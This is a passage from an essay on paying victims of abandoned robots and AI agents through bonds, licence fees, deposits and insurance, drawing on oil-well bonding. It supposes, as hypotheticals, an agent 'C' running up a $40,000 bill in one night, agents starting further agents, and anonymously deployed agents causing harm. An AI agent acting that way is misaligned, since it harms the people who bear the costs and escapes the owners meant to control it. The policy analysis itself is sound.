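Victims are more likely to be paid if the money is set aside while the owner is still around. Stone and Stone suggest requiring a bond or insurance for each robot. They also propose a licence fee that reflects how hard the robot would be to find and capture. Whoever caught an abandoned robot would receive the fee, and an owner who disposed of their robot properly would get back some or all of the fee.

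A company that drills for oil on US federal land must eventually plug the well and restore the site, and it provides a bond in case it doesn't. The bond may cover only a small part of the cost. In 2019 the US Government Accountability Office reported that bonds averaged $2,122 per well, while it estimated that clean-up would cost $20,000 for a low-cost well and $145,000 for a high-cost one.

A small bond also gives the company little reason to do the work. If *b* is the bond and *k* the cost of cleaning up, a company with nothing else to lose saves

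$$k - b$$

by walking away. For a cheap well with an average bond, that is almost $18,000. In 2021 Congress set aside $4.7 billion of public money for plugging abandoned wells.

The bonds were small partly because the minimum amounts had not changed since 1960. A company could also cover all its wells in a state with a single $25,000 bond, so each new well left less money for the others. A 2024 rule raised the statewide minimum to $500,000, but a company with 100 wells would still need to provide only $5,000 per well, a quarter of the cost of a cheap cleanup.

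A single deposit for all of a firm's agents would have the same weakness, especially if the agents can start others. When C started D, the same money would have to cover one more agent. A better rule would tie the deposit to the total amount the agents are allowed to spend and make C share its allowance with D, as Telescript did with computation.

Unlike wells, agents may cost little to clean up but do expensive harm. Switching off C's server takes a few minutes once someone has found it, but C can run up a $40,000 bill in one night. A deposit large enough to cover that would burden a small firm. At 5% interest, tying up $40,000 costs $2,000 a year. If one agent in 200 caused a loss of that size each year, the average loss would be only $200 per agent, so insurance could be much cheaper than a deposit. These figures are invented, and insurers have little experience to help them estimate the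 real ones. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies.

Insurance could also help stop an abandoned process, because the policy has to be renewed. If Ana's firm closed and the premiums stopped, the insurer could alert the server company, which could suspend C. But many liability policies pay only for claims made while they are in force. If the joinery discovered the problem a month after such a policy lapsed, it would get nothing. A compulsory scheme would need policies that cover harm done during the insured period, whenever the victim claims.

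Someone who deploys an agent anonymously to avoid responsibility is unlikely to buy insurance. Anyone the agent harmed would still depend on a compensation fund. If that fund followed the motor insurance model, insured owners would pay for it.
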